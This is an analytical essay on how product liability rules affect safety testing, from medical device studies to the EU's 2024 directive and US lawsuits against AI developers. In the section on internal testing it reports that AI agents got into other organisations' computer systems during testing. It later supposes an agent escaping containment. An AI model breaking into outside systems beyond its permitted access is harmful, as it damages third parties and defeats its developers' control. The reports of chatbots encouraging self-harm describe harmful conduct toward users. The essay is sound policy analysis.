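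Among the devices that did reach the market, the share of reports that involved a death or injury was 21 percentage points lower for those introduced during litigation and 47 points lower for those introduced afterwards.

These are large differences, but Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients received each device, so fewer reports could mean fewer patients. The lower share of serious reports is harder to explain this way, but doctors may have stopped using a type of device on their sickest patients after reading about the lawsuits. The rise in safety patents doesn't have this problem. Together, the reports and patents make it more likely than not that litigation led to safer devices, but they don't show how much safer.

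### Injury reports that the FDA didn't publish

Galasso and Luo also studied two natural experiments, events that changed the risk of lawsuits for some devices but not others. The first began as an attempt to reduce paperwork.

Device makers must report injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, which normally puts the reports in a public database that lawyers search for products to sue over. In the 1990s about 15 people reviewed the thousands of reports that arrived every month, so the FDA allowed makers of certain devices to send quarterly summaries instead, which it didn't publish. The programme started collecting reports in 1999 for 12 categories of device and grew to about 100. The FDA ended it in June 2019, three months after Kaiser Health News revealed its existence. A former head of the FDA told the news service that he had known nothing about the programme. Between 1999 and June 2019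 it received 5.8 million reports, and the public database received 8.2 million.

Another 1,000 public reports about a company's device in a year was associated with an increase of about 0.4 percentage points in the chance of litigation, which is as large as the average chance in the whole sample, while another 1,000 hidden reports made no difference. If injuries alone led to lawsuits, both kinds of report should have predicted them equally well.

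The hidden reports may have described harm that was less likely to lead to a claim than the harm in the public reports, because the FDA told companies not to use the summaries for deaths or for certain serious injuries. But 39% of the hidden reports involved an injury or a death, and the result held when Galasso and Luo left out the 12 original categories, whose problems lawyers might already have known about.

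This suggests that a liability rule has little effect when outsiders can't see a pattern of injuries. A patient whose implant fails may blame bad luck or her surgeon until she learns that thousands of others have had the same problem. Making a defect easier to prove wouldn't help her if she never suspected one.

Publication also means that a company's honest reports can lead to lawsuits against it. American law generally keeps these compulsory reports out of evidence so as not to discourage them, but lawyers can still read them and use them to find clients. Galasso and Luo ask whether publication makes companies and doctors report less, but they can't tell from their data. A public register of AI failures would help victims recognise what had hurt them, but it could also give developers another reason not to look for faults.

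### Devices that had passed the strictest review

The second natural experiment is a Supreme Court decision, *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). The riskiest new devices, such as implanted defibrillators, normally need premarket approval, which requires the maker to show with clinical studies that the device is safe and effective. For most other devices that need review, the maker only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Court held that federal law pre-empts state injury claims, whether in negligence or strict liability, about the features the FDA has examined in a premarket approval, usually the design. Devices reviewed only for substantial equivalence got no such protection.

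After 2008, the chance of litigation over devices with premarket approval fell by about 3 percentage points compared with high-risk devices that went through a lighter review process, a large drop given how rare this litigation is. Lawyers could still claim that a company had made a device incorrectly, and some tried to frame their cases that way.

Before the ruling, litigation over devices with premarket approval was associated with a 12-percentage-point fall in the likelihood of a new application. Afterwards, the estimated effect was roughly zero. In their 2024 summary for the Cato Institute, Galasso and Luo write that the ruling prevented any such decrease. Their explanation is plausible, because a claim about a manufacturing error gives a company little reason to delay a new design. But few of these lawsuits remained after 2008, so the later estimate is very imprecise and doesn't rule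 out a fall as large as before.

*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) found that approvals also rose after the ruling in high-risk device categories relative to low-risk ones. Companies seem to have brought more products to market where the ruling had removed the most liability. The increase in approvals doesn't show whether those products were safer, or whether their makers looked for faults as hard as before.

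Galasso and Luo also used the hidden reports and *Riegel* to check their main result. They looked only at differences in litigation that came from these events, since a company's own plans for new products were unlikely to have caused them. Applications fell in each check, but the estimated drops ranged from 109 to 353 percentage points, and a likelihood of 37% can't fall by more than 37 points. Galasso and Luo read the larger numbers as a sign that their main estimate may be too low. It seems safer to conclude that the checks support the direction of the effect but provide almost no evidence about its size.

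*Riegel* is most relevant to AI as an example of legal protection that a company has to earn. The maker of an AI diagnostic tool could avoid many claims about its design by taking the tool through premarket approval, but not by showing that it resembles an older tool. The rule gives companies a reason to produce clinical evidence before sale, but less reason to look for design faults afterwards, when a device has reached many more patients than any trial could include.

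### Can these results be carried over to AI?

Both studies measure how companies respond to being sued or to the fear of being sued. Neither compares negligence with a defect rule. Patients usually allege both in the same lawsuit, and the data record only that a lawsuit exists. If a defect rule led to more lawsuits against AI developers, the device results would suggest some of the consequences, but they don't show how many more lawsuits there would be.

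Patents and FDA applications also contain no information about testing inside companies. A defendant might double its testing of an old device, or cancel it on a lawyer's advice, and neither decision would appear in these records. The increase in safety patents suggests that engineers were working on known problems, but it does not show whether companies were looking for unknown ones.

Some of the results probably wouldn't carry over even if AI developers faced similar lawsuits. A device company can keep selling its old knee implant for seven years while it waits for a case to end. A leading AI developer that released nothing new for seven years would lose most of its customers, so it is more likely to keep updating its model and say little about which changes fixed a fault. Smaller features would be easier to hold back. For example, a developer facing lawsuits over medical advice could delay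 an improved health feature without delaying updates to the rest of its product.

The effect may not be as narrow for AI developers either. Device companies slowed down only in the category under litigation, partly because large ones divide their staff and money between separate divisions. But a single general-purpose AI model may answer medical questions, write code and tutor children. Retraining it to give safer medical advice could change its other answers, and lawyers in an unrelated case might ask why those answers changed.

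### Base models and raw materials

Many companies build their products on a base model, a general-purpose AI model that they rent or download from another developer. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where the DuPont problem could recur. They expect it when large suppliers can leave a risky market at little cost, when many of their customers are small enough to go bankrupt after an accident, and when nobody can predict the harm well enough to insure against it or divide the risk by contract.

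Suppose a start-up sells the AI health assistant and pays $50,000 a year for access to a base model (the figures are invented). After several users suffer serious bleeds, the start-up goes bankrupt and the users sue the base model's developer. If the developer expects to spend $2 million on its defence, then even if it were certain to win, the case would cost it as much as 40 years of revenue from that customer. It could respond by banning all medical products. Careful companies would then lose access along with careless ones, as makers of heart valves did after Vitek.

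Supplier liability can have benefits, as Galasso and Luo acknowledge. When an implant maker can escape its debts through bankruptcy, a supplier that has to pay will charge more or refuse to sell, which can keep harmful products off the market. This works well only if the supplier can tell safe customers from dangerous ones. DuPont couldn't, because it knew little about jaw surgery and its polymers had thousands of other uses.

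A base model's developer is in a better position to prevent harm than DuPont was. If the start-up uses the model over the internet, the developer can often see the questions and answers, test how the model handles drug combinations and cut off one customer without banning the rest. It can do much less once a customer has downloaded the model's weights. But in both cases the developer trained the model that produced the bad advice, whereas DuPont sold a plain material that Vitek shaped into a joint.

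AI developers may also have more to lose by leaving a market than polymer suppliers did. By one 1995 estimate, suppliers earned only about 0.005% as much from implants as they did elsewhere. Medicine, law and finance could be important markets for AI developers, and some developers sell their own products to the same users, so they would be more reluctant to leave than DuPont was. If a developer did leave, its customers could switch to another model more easily than an implant maker could replace a polymer, though some might choose a downloadable model that nobody monitors.

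The 1998 Act caused little loss of safety research, because polymer suppliers were badly placed to discover that a jaw implant would break up. A similar exemption for developers of base models, however, would protect the company best able to find many of the faults and leave the liability with a start-up that may have no access to the training data and no money to pay damages.

The Act's exceptions would prevent some of this. If the start-up gave the assistant an outdated list of drug interactions, the base model's developer would resemble DuPont and could reasonably expect an early dismissal. If the model had learned from its training data that ibuprofen is safe with blood thinners, the input would be defective, and the exemption wouldn't apply. Most real cases would probably fall between these two. In those cases, a court would need to know how the model behaved before the start-up changed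 it, and the best evidence would often be the developer's tests.

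## The European Union's defect rule for software and AI

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives that covered harm from AI, one based on fault and the other on defects. (A directive requires each member state to write certain rules into its own law.) Under the fault-based one, the AI Liability Directive, victims would still have had to show that somebody was careless. But courts could have ordered the developers of high-risk AI systems to hand over evidence, presumed carelessness if they refused, and in some cases presumed that the carelessness had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

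The defect-based proposal became law as the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. An AI model released in November 2026 stays under the old rules, though lawyers will probably argue about when a later update makes it a new product. The directive strengthens the defect claim, but victims can still sue for carelessness under national law.

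Member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws. Less than four months before the deadline, only three had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

| Progress in late summer 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law passed | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
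| First steps, but no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October despite objections from the industry federation BDI, whose *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen* (2026) criticised the inclusion of software. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament later that month, but there was still no government bill on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

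A directive doesn't bind private companies until a country has written it into national law. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim would have to sue under the old law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

### Who counts as the maker of an AI product

Suppose the company with the AI health assistant releases it in Germany in January 2027. A user on a blood thinner follows its advice to take ibuprofen and suffers a serious bleed.

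She first has to show that the assistant is a product. Article 4 of the directive explicitly includes software, while American courts still disagree about whether software is a product. The preamble, reproduced in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, adds that software counts whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

The company might still argue that it gave her only information, which the preamble excludes. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. The user would reply that her complaint is about the software that produced the advice. Her argument seems stronger, since the company's would exclude much of what chatbots do from the defect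 rule, but European courts have not settled the question.

If a start-up built the assistant on another developer's base model, she may be able to sue both companies. Article 8 makes the maker of a defective component liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and she can recover her full loss from either. The American exemption for suppliers of implant materials does nearly the opposite. The base model's developer escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the start-up's design or instructions. It therefore has reason to test how its model answers medical questions before customers change it, and to keep the results.

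A developer can't use its terms of service to exclude this liability, and national law can't cap it. Giving the model away may not avoid liability either, because the directive exempts open-source software only when someone develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. Januschewsky doubts that a free tool on a company's website would qualify. Model weights that a developer publishes to attract paying customers probably wouldn't qualify either.

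### Losses that the directive leaves out

Article 6 covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data. It excludes data used for professional purposes and property used only for work. Only people, not companies, can claim, and they can't claim for financial loss alone. JPMorgan, for example, leaves its customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent, and ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive wouldn't change this.

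Because of these limits, the directive gives developers a much stronger reason to search for dangerous medical advice than for faults that damage business networks. If an AI agent did €100 million of damage to a hospital's network, the developer would owe the hospital nothing under the directive, although patients injured as a result could claim. The incentive to find network-damaging faults comes mainly from contracts and national fault law.

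Others can take over an injured person's claim, including an insurer that has paid for her treatment. This could matter a good deal for faults that no single patient would notice. A health insurer with millions of members can more easily see that many of them bled after using the same assistant, and it can afford a lawsuit.

### How a court decides whether an AI system is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including foreseeable uses, the needs of the intended users and the product's instructions. Article 7 doesn't list the company's care in developing the product, so testing helps the company under this rule only by making the assistant safer.

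The list also omits the cost of a safer design, though it is not exhaustive. Germany's Federal Court of Justice weighed costs and benefits under the old directive in a 2009 case about car airbags. If courts keep weighing them this way, users will still bear much of the residual harm, as they do under the American risk-utility test.

The court must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning after release affects it. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. This makes it harder for an AI developer to argue that it isn't liable because its model is unpredictable, the defence that Weil expects to succeed in American negligence cases. A developer that lets a model learn from its users therefore has a reason to keep testing the model after release.

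Article 7 may also influence how a developer announces repairs. A court can treat a recall or other safety intervention as evidence about the product. But it can't find the old version defective only because the developer later released an improved one, such as a version with a drug-interaction check. A public warning that explains the danger could help a user's claim more than the update alone, so the developer may prefer, as in Texas, to make the repair without explaining it.

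### What the company has to disclose

In many European countries, victims have had little access to a company's internal documents. Under Article 9, a user who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets, so disclosure is narrower than in American discovery.

The court can also require the company to present its evidence in an understandable form. Reed Smith notes that this may mean compiling or classifying data, as well as producing existing documents. Suppose the company has the assistant's answers to 1,000 test questions but never wrote a report on them. A court might order a summary, which would show the 14 dangerous answers. This weakens one reason for avoiding written reports, because the company can't rely on confusing records to obscure its test results.

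Sending the findings through the company's own lawyers may also offer less protection from disclosure than it would in the United States, because many member states do not treat communications with in-house lawyers as privileged.

If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The company can try to rebut the presumption, but it would also have to explain why the evidence is missing. CMS's *New evidence law in product liability* (2025) predicts that some companies will respond by disclosing so much material that it could overwhelm the victim. The requirement to present evidence clearly is meant to prevent this.

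The presumption is a weak threat to a company whose records would lose it the case anyway. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the user claims €100,000. She has a 60% chance of winning without a damning test report and a 90% chance with it. If the court discovers that the company withheld the report, her chance rises to 95%. Let d be the probability of that discovery. The company expects to pay €90,000 if it discloses the report and

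€60,000 × (1 − d) + €95,000 × d

if it doesn't. Withholding the report is cheaper unless d is above about 0.86. National penalties for misleading a court and the risk to the company's reputation would have to do most of the work.

Article 9 also applies only to evidence that the company has at its disposal. A company that never ran the test has no result to withhold, so the presumption for withheld evidence doesn't penalize it for not testing, although other presumptions can.

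### When the court presumes a defect or its effect

The user normally has to prove that the assistant was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. Article 10 creates a presumption in her favour in five situations, and the company can try to rebut each one.

| Situation | What the court presumes | Records that could help the company |
|---|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | The missing evidence, if it is favourable |
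| The product broke a safety law meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | Evidence that the product was safe despite the breach |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | Defect | Logs of what the product did |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation | Logs or medical evidence that point to another cause |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causation is likely | Whichever is likely, or both | Tests of the behaviour that the victim complains about |

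If the user shows that the assistant lacked a working check for blood thinners, the court would presume that this defect caused her stomach bleed, because a bleed is typical of such a defect. The company would then need evidence that she never received the advice or already had an ulcer, which would be difficult to produce without logs. Logs help victims too, but under these rules a developer can't assume that missing evidence will count in its favour.

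The rule in the fourth row could also encourage developers to measure rare errors. Suppose a defective diagnostic tool causes one in ten of the missed diagnoses among patients whose doctors use it, and doctors would have missed the other nine anyway. If courts presume causation, a developer that has never measured this may have to pay all ten patients. A developer with good data can show that the tool probably didn't cause any particular patient's missed diagnosis. This incentive resembles the one in Wagner's proposal for untested chemicals. But the same data could defeat all ten claims, including the claim of the patient the tool harmed.

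Safety regulation can also support injured users' claims, as the row about safety laws shows. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) gives the example of the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for connected products and applies in full from 11 December 2027. A developer that skips a required security measure could face a fine and also make it easier for injured users to sue. The AI Act may work the same way for medical systems and other high-risk uses, but in 2026 the EU delayed a core part of that law, and victims can't rely on the breach of a duty before it applies.

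The fifth row depends on what judges consider "excessively difficult". Finland and Sweden used less demanding wording in their draft laws, and Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) expects the practical effect of the new rules on software faults in Germany to become clear only after the first judgments.

### Faults that nobody could have found

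Article 11 contains the development-risk defence, which covers defects that no one could have discovered given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the Court of Justice explained that this state of knowledge means the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the company knew or what was usual in its industry.

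A developer therefore can't escape liability by showing that it didn't know about the fault. Evidence of thorough testing helps only if it also shows that nobody else could have found the fault. As explained earlier, the defence still gives developers little reason to invent new tests.

Under the 1985 directive, the defence depended on what science could discover when the company put the product into circulation. Under the new directive, it also depends on what science could discover while the product remains under the manufacturer's control. Suppose that in January 2027 nobody could have discovered that the assistant's drug check fails on one misspelling, but researchers publish a method that exposes the failure in June, and the assistant injures a user in September. The company controls the model throughout, so it will probably lose the defence for that injury. This gives it a reason to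 follow safety research and retest models it has already released.

Member states can remove the defence. Finland has long disallowed it, Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products, and Hungary limits it for medicines that patients use as instructed. Finland has just over 1% of the EU's population, so its rule alone would probably not change how a developer searches for faults. But any member state could abolish the defence for a specific category of products, such as the most capable AI models, if it could show that this is proportionate and in the public interest. It would have to notify the Commission first and might have to wait six months.

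### Updates and missing updates

A company can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. Article 11 removes this defence when the defect comes from software, a faulty update or the lack of an update needed for safety, provided that the cause was within the manufacturer's control.

"Control" includes the ability to supply updates, even if the company no longer does so. A developer that stops supporting an old model may therefore still be liable for it. A company that finds a cheap repair for a hosted model gains very little by delaying it, because it remains liable for injuries in the meantime. The company also has to test the repair, because an update can introduce new faults. If a user controls her own copy and ignores the update, the court can reduce her compensation because she was partly at fault.

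A company gains one legal advantage by telling users about the fault. A victim has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Explaining what went wrong starts that period for the users the company reaches. If the company stays silent, a user may be able to sue up to ten years after the product's release, or 25 years if an injury takes a long time to appear. But for a company, a shorter deadline doesn't make up for alerting thousands of people who might never have sued, so Ben-Shahar's argument about recalls still applies.

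### Harm during internal testing

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly got into other organisations' computer systems during testing. Stanciuc reports that one of the organisations was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) writes that the incidents revived the debate about who should pay when an AI system causes harm before it goes on sale.

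Someone harmed by such a test would struggle to claim compensation under the directive, because it applies to products that a company has placed on the market or put into service. Placing a product on the market means supplying it to others in the EU for the first time, which a developer doesn't do when it tests an unreleased agent on its own computers.

Putting into service is less clear. Article 4 defines it as the first use of a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, if the company hasn't already placed the product on the market. It also counts a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. Three situations show where the line might fall:

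- A developer's Dublin office uses an unreleased agent to write the company's software. This looks like putting it into service, because the company is using it commercially in the EU.
- The same office runs the agent only to find out whether it is dangerous. A victim could call this commercial use, while the developer could say that a test comes before any use.
- The developer runs the test in California, and the agent breaks into a computer in Paris. The victim would have to argue that the agent's activity in Paris was a use in the EU, which would stretch the definition.

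If the case reached court, the developer would have to prove that it had neither placed the agent on the market nor put it into service. Logs showing that the test was closed would help, as would a written policy separating testing from ordinary work. Even if the developer failed to prove this, the directive covers only certain kinds of damage and compensates only people, so a company whose servers the agent disrupted couldn't claim.

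Such a company would need a contract or a claim under national fault law. For a fault claim, it would have to show, for example, that the developer had connected the test to the internet without reasonable safeguards. The evidence would be in the developer's test environment, and the company couldn't use the directive's disclosure rules to get it.

### The split in the European Parliament

On 22 October 2026, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed in the European Parliament about whether to bring back AI liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to revive it. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. She compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay for the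 damage.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that Europe needs less regulation and that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules, some of which haven't taken effect yet. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had made a similar argument earlier that month. But the disagreement is partly within parties. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right, had criticised the enforcement of the AI Act and was among the members who saw gaps in the law.

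Comparing AI to a phone charger supports the directive that the EU has already adopted more than it supports a new law. Once a country has put the directive into effect, someone injured there by a new AI product will have much the same claim as someone injured by a charger. The comparison gives no reason to compensate a business whose systems an AI agent damages, because the directive wouldn't compensate a company for an office fire caused by a charger either.

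Kokalari's argument is stronger on finding faults than on compensation. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Within weeks it was asking developers about their safety practices, without waiting for someone to suffer harm and sue. But a fine under the AI Act doesn't compensate the victim, and the Commission needs enough expert staff to ask good questions.

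Extending liability to testing could either help or hurt the search for faults. In the earlier testing example, with amounts in millions, a hidden fault had an expected cost of 10 after release, while testing and any necessary repair cost 4.4. Suppose the victims are businesses, and under fault law the developer expects to pay for only half of their losses, or 5. It still tests, because 4.4 is less than 5. Suppose also that the test has an expected cost of 1 to outsiders, because the agent might escape. If a new law made the developer pay for this too, testing would cost 5.4, and releasing the model untested would cost the developer less.

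The developer might instead spend 0.3 on stronger security that prevents an escape. Testing would then cost 4.7, so it would still be worthwhile and much safer for everyone else. The new law would discourage testing only if good containment were expensive or unreliable, and if the developer still paid for too little of the harm its released models do to businesses. Van Sparrentak's proposal to cover testing is therefore safer as part of a law that also improves businesses' claims after release.

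## How American courts and legislators apply the two rules to AI

American plaintiffs can plead negligence and a product defect in the same lawsuit and win if either claim succeeds. The best-known lawsuits against AI developers plead both, so judges must apply both rules to AI at once. Legislators have given them little guidance. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states that no American jurisdiction has enacted a strict liability rule for AI products.

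### When a chatbot app counts as a product

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after months of conversations with characters on Character Technologies' app, Character.AI. She pleaded both strict product liability and negligence. Character Technologies replied that the app was a service and not a product, which would have defeated the strict liability claim but not the negligence claim.

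In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let both kinds of claim go ahead. As Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports, she treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia complained partly about what the characters had said, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, but Conway reasoned that these conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

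The judge's distinction would be awkward to apply in the health-assistant case, because the answer that hurt the user looks like an idea or expression. The user's lawyers would do better to argue that the defect was the missing drug-interaction check. If the model had instead learned from its training data that ibuprofen is safe with blood thinners, the company could argue that she was suing over an idea. The ruling therefore gives developers a stronger reason to look for missing safeguards than for false things their models have learned, although either could cause the same bleed.

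Other judges don't have to follow Conway. She had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. In July 2025 she declined to send the question straight to an appeal court, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or the company careless. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the companies also agreed in principle to settle several similar lawsuits.

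### What OpenAI's testing is worth in the Raine case

Adam Raine killed himself in April 2025, aged 16. His parents' *First Amended Complaint* accuses OpenAI of unsafe design and inadequate warnings, and pleads each as both strict product liability and negligence. They say that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought forward the 2024 launch of GPT-4o to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2025).

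OpenAI responded in November 2025 that the model had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. In its court filing, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*, it also blamed "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Insurance Journal (2025) that the company "tries to find fault in everyone else". OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint used selected parts of Adam's chats, and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

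Thorough testing could be a complete defence against the negligence claims. OpenAI would have to persuade the jury that it ran the tests a reasonable developer would have run and acted sensibly on the results. It would have to produce those tests, and the family's lawyers could then ask what each one measured and how long the staff had to run it.

Testing is a much weaker defense against the claim of defective design. Under *Barker*, the California loader case, a jury can find a design defective no matter how careful the company was. If the jury weighs the design's risks and benefits, OpenAI's tests would help the company only if they showed that a safer design was impractical or had serious drawbacks.

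Testing also matters to the strict liability claim about warnings, because California limits such claims to dangers that were known or knowable. OpenAI could cite a good test that found nothing as evidence that it could not have known of the danger, and the family could cite a test that found it.

A record of testing is therefore worth less to a developer when the plaintiff pleads both negligence and design defect. In a hypothetical case, suppose a family sues for $10 million, and a jury would find negligence 60% of the time without evidence of testing and 20% of the time with it, but would find a design defect 50% of the time either way.

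| Claims | Expected damages without evidence of testing | Expected damages with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence only | $6 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| Both, if the two findings are independent | $8 million | $6 million | $2 million |
| Both, if the two findings overlap as much as possible | $6 million | $5 million | $1 million |

The last row is probably closer to a real trial, since much of the same evidence bears on both claims. The table leaves out the best reason to test, which is that finding and fixing a fault makes the injury less likely.

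OpenAI's other main defence, which doesn't depend on the choice of rule, is that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars the Raines' claims. Section 230 protects online services from many claims over content that other people post. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) notes substantial doubts about whether it covers AI, because the model produces the answer itself. If this defence succeeded, OpenAI would have less reason to test, whichever rule applied.

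### The lawsuits that followed

In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raines' case. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to the National Law Review. Coordinated cases move slowly, and in August Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the lawyers who would lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more people sued in October and that the group behind their lawsuits expects the cases to join the same proceeding.

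A separate federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April to pause the suit, because the state cases wouldn't resolve all of its claims. The ruling didn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

Some of the newer claims resemble the health-assistant example. In July 2026 a Florida pastor sued OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT. He says the advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. They say ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, and was in effect practising medicine without a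 licence (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

That last allegation could also help OpenAI. Sharkey explains that courts have generally spared doctors and other professionals from strict liability because they sell services that depend on judgment. If ChatGPT acted as a doctor, OpenAI could say that it provided a service and owes damages only if it was careless. The parents would then have to prove negligence. A user who blames a missing software check has a stronger case for calling the assistant a product.

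When a user harms somebody else, the dispute is more about what the developer could have foreseen. A woman suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). This defence could give developers less reason to monitor conversations, because a developer that looks for dangerous ones will find it harder to say it could not have known about them. But a jury might also blame a developer for not monitoring.

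State governments have brought a different kind of claim. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix write that the October lawsuits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Such a claim depends on the difference between what a company told the public and what it knew. An unfavourable test result is therefore a legal risk mostly to a company that has advertised the opposite, so these lawsuits probably discourage companies from overstating safety more than from testing. Iowa also brings a separate count over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents, which is one of the few attempts so far to hold a developer liable for the testing itself.

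### The AI LEAD Act and state laws

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would class AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. The bill uses both rules. Its design claim would depend on whether the developer took reasonable care and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, a test much like the Restatement (Third)'s. A separate claim would make a developer strictly liable for a product in an unreasonably dangerous, defective condition.

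A developer could still contest foreseeability and causation. It would not have to warn of obvious risks, though the bill presumes that a risk is not obvious to anyone under 18. The developer could not use its terms of service to escape liability. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

The bill would help the health-assistant user mainly by settling whether software is a product. It would help her less in California, where she can already plead a defect without proving carelessness, than in Texas, where she has to prove that a safer alternative existed. It would also make the value of a developer's testing record more uniform across the country. The earlier figures suggest that this value is fairly low wherever victims can use both rules.

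States have passed narrower rules. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame somebody else. A developer can therefore argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen what its model did, and evidence that it searched for dangers remains useful for that argument.

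Colorado's 2026 law, which replaced its earlier AI Act, addresses how developers share liability with the businesses that use their systems. Nguyen and colleagues explain that it applies to discrimination claims over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. Courts divide fault between the developer and the business according to how much each was to blame. For example, a jury might find a bank 70% at fault for a biased lending system and the system's developer 30% at fault. Under the EU directive, by contrast, an injured person can recover full damages from either of two liable companies.

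Colorado's rule gives a developer a good reason to test for bias and tell its customers the results, since a bank that ignores a clear warning will probably bear more of the fault. The developer has much less reason to test and withhold the results, because doing so would shift fault back to the developer. The rule wouldn't help the health-assistant user, whose injury has nothing to do with discrimination.

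In March 2025 OpenAI also suggested to the White House that companies cooperating voluntarily with the federal government should receive liability protections, including pre-emption of state rules on the security of frontier models. Medical device makers earn their protection by showing regulators clinical evidence, but a voluntary partnership would encourage comparable testing only if the government examined the models before granting protection.

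### Does a defect rule avoid the need to look inside the company?

Sharkey favours a defect rule because it focuses on the product rather than on developers' "often-opaque" practices. Under this rule, a victim doesn't have to reconstruct what the engineers did, and the developer has a reason to release a safer design. In the health-assistant case, the user's expert could ask the assistant the same question again and show that it has no working check.

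Sharkey also thinks that lawsuits bring out information. Drug trials can't show how a medicine will affect everyone who later takes it, and the Supreme Court has noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs. The threat of lawsuits encourages drug makers to keep looking for side effects after approval, and regulators can use the findings to set better rules. Sharkey would rely on product liability in the same way for AI until regulators know enough to write good standards. Product law can require developers to keep testing a model after its release and to warn of new dangers.

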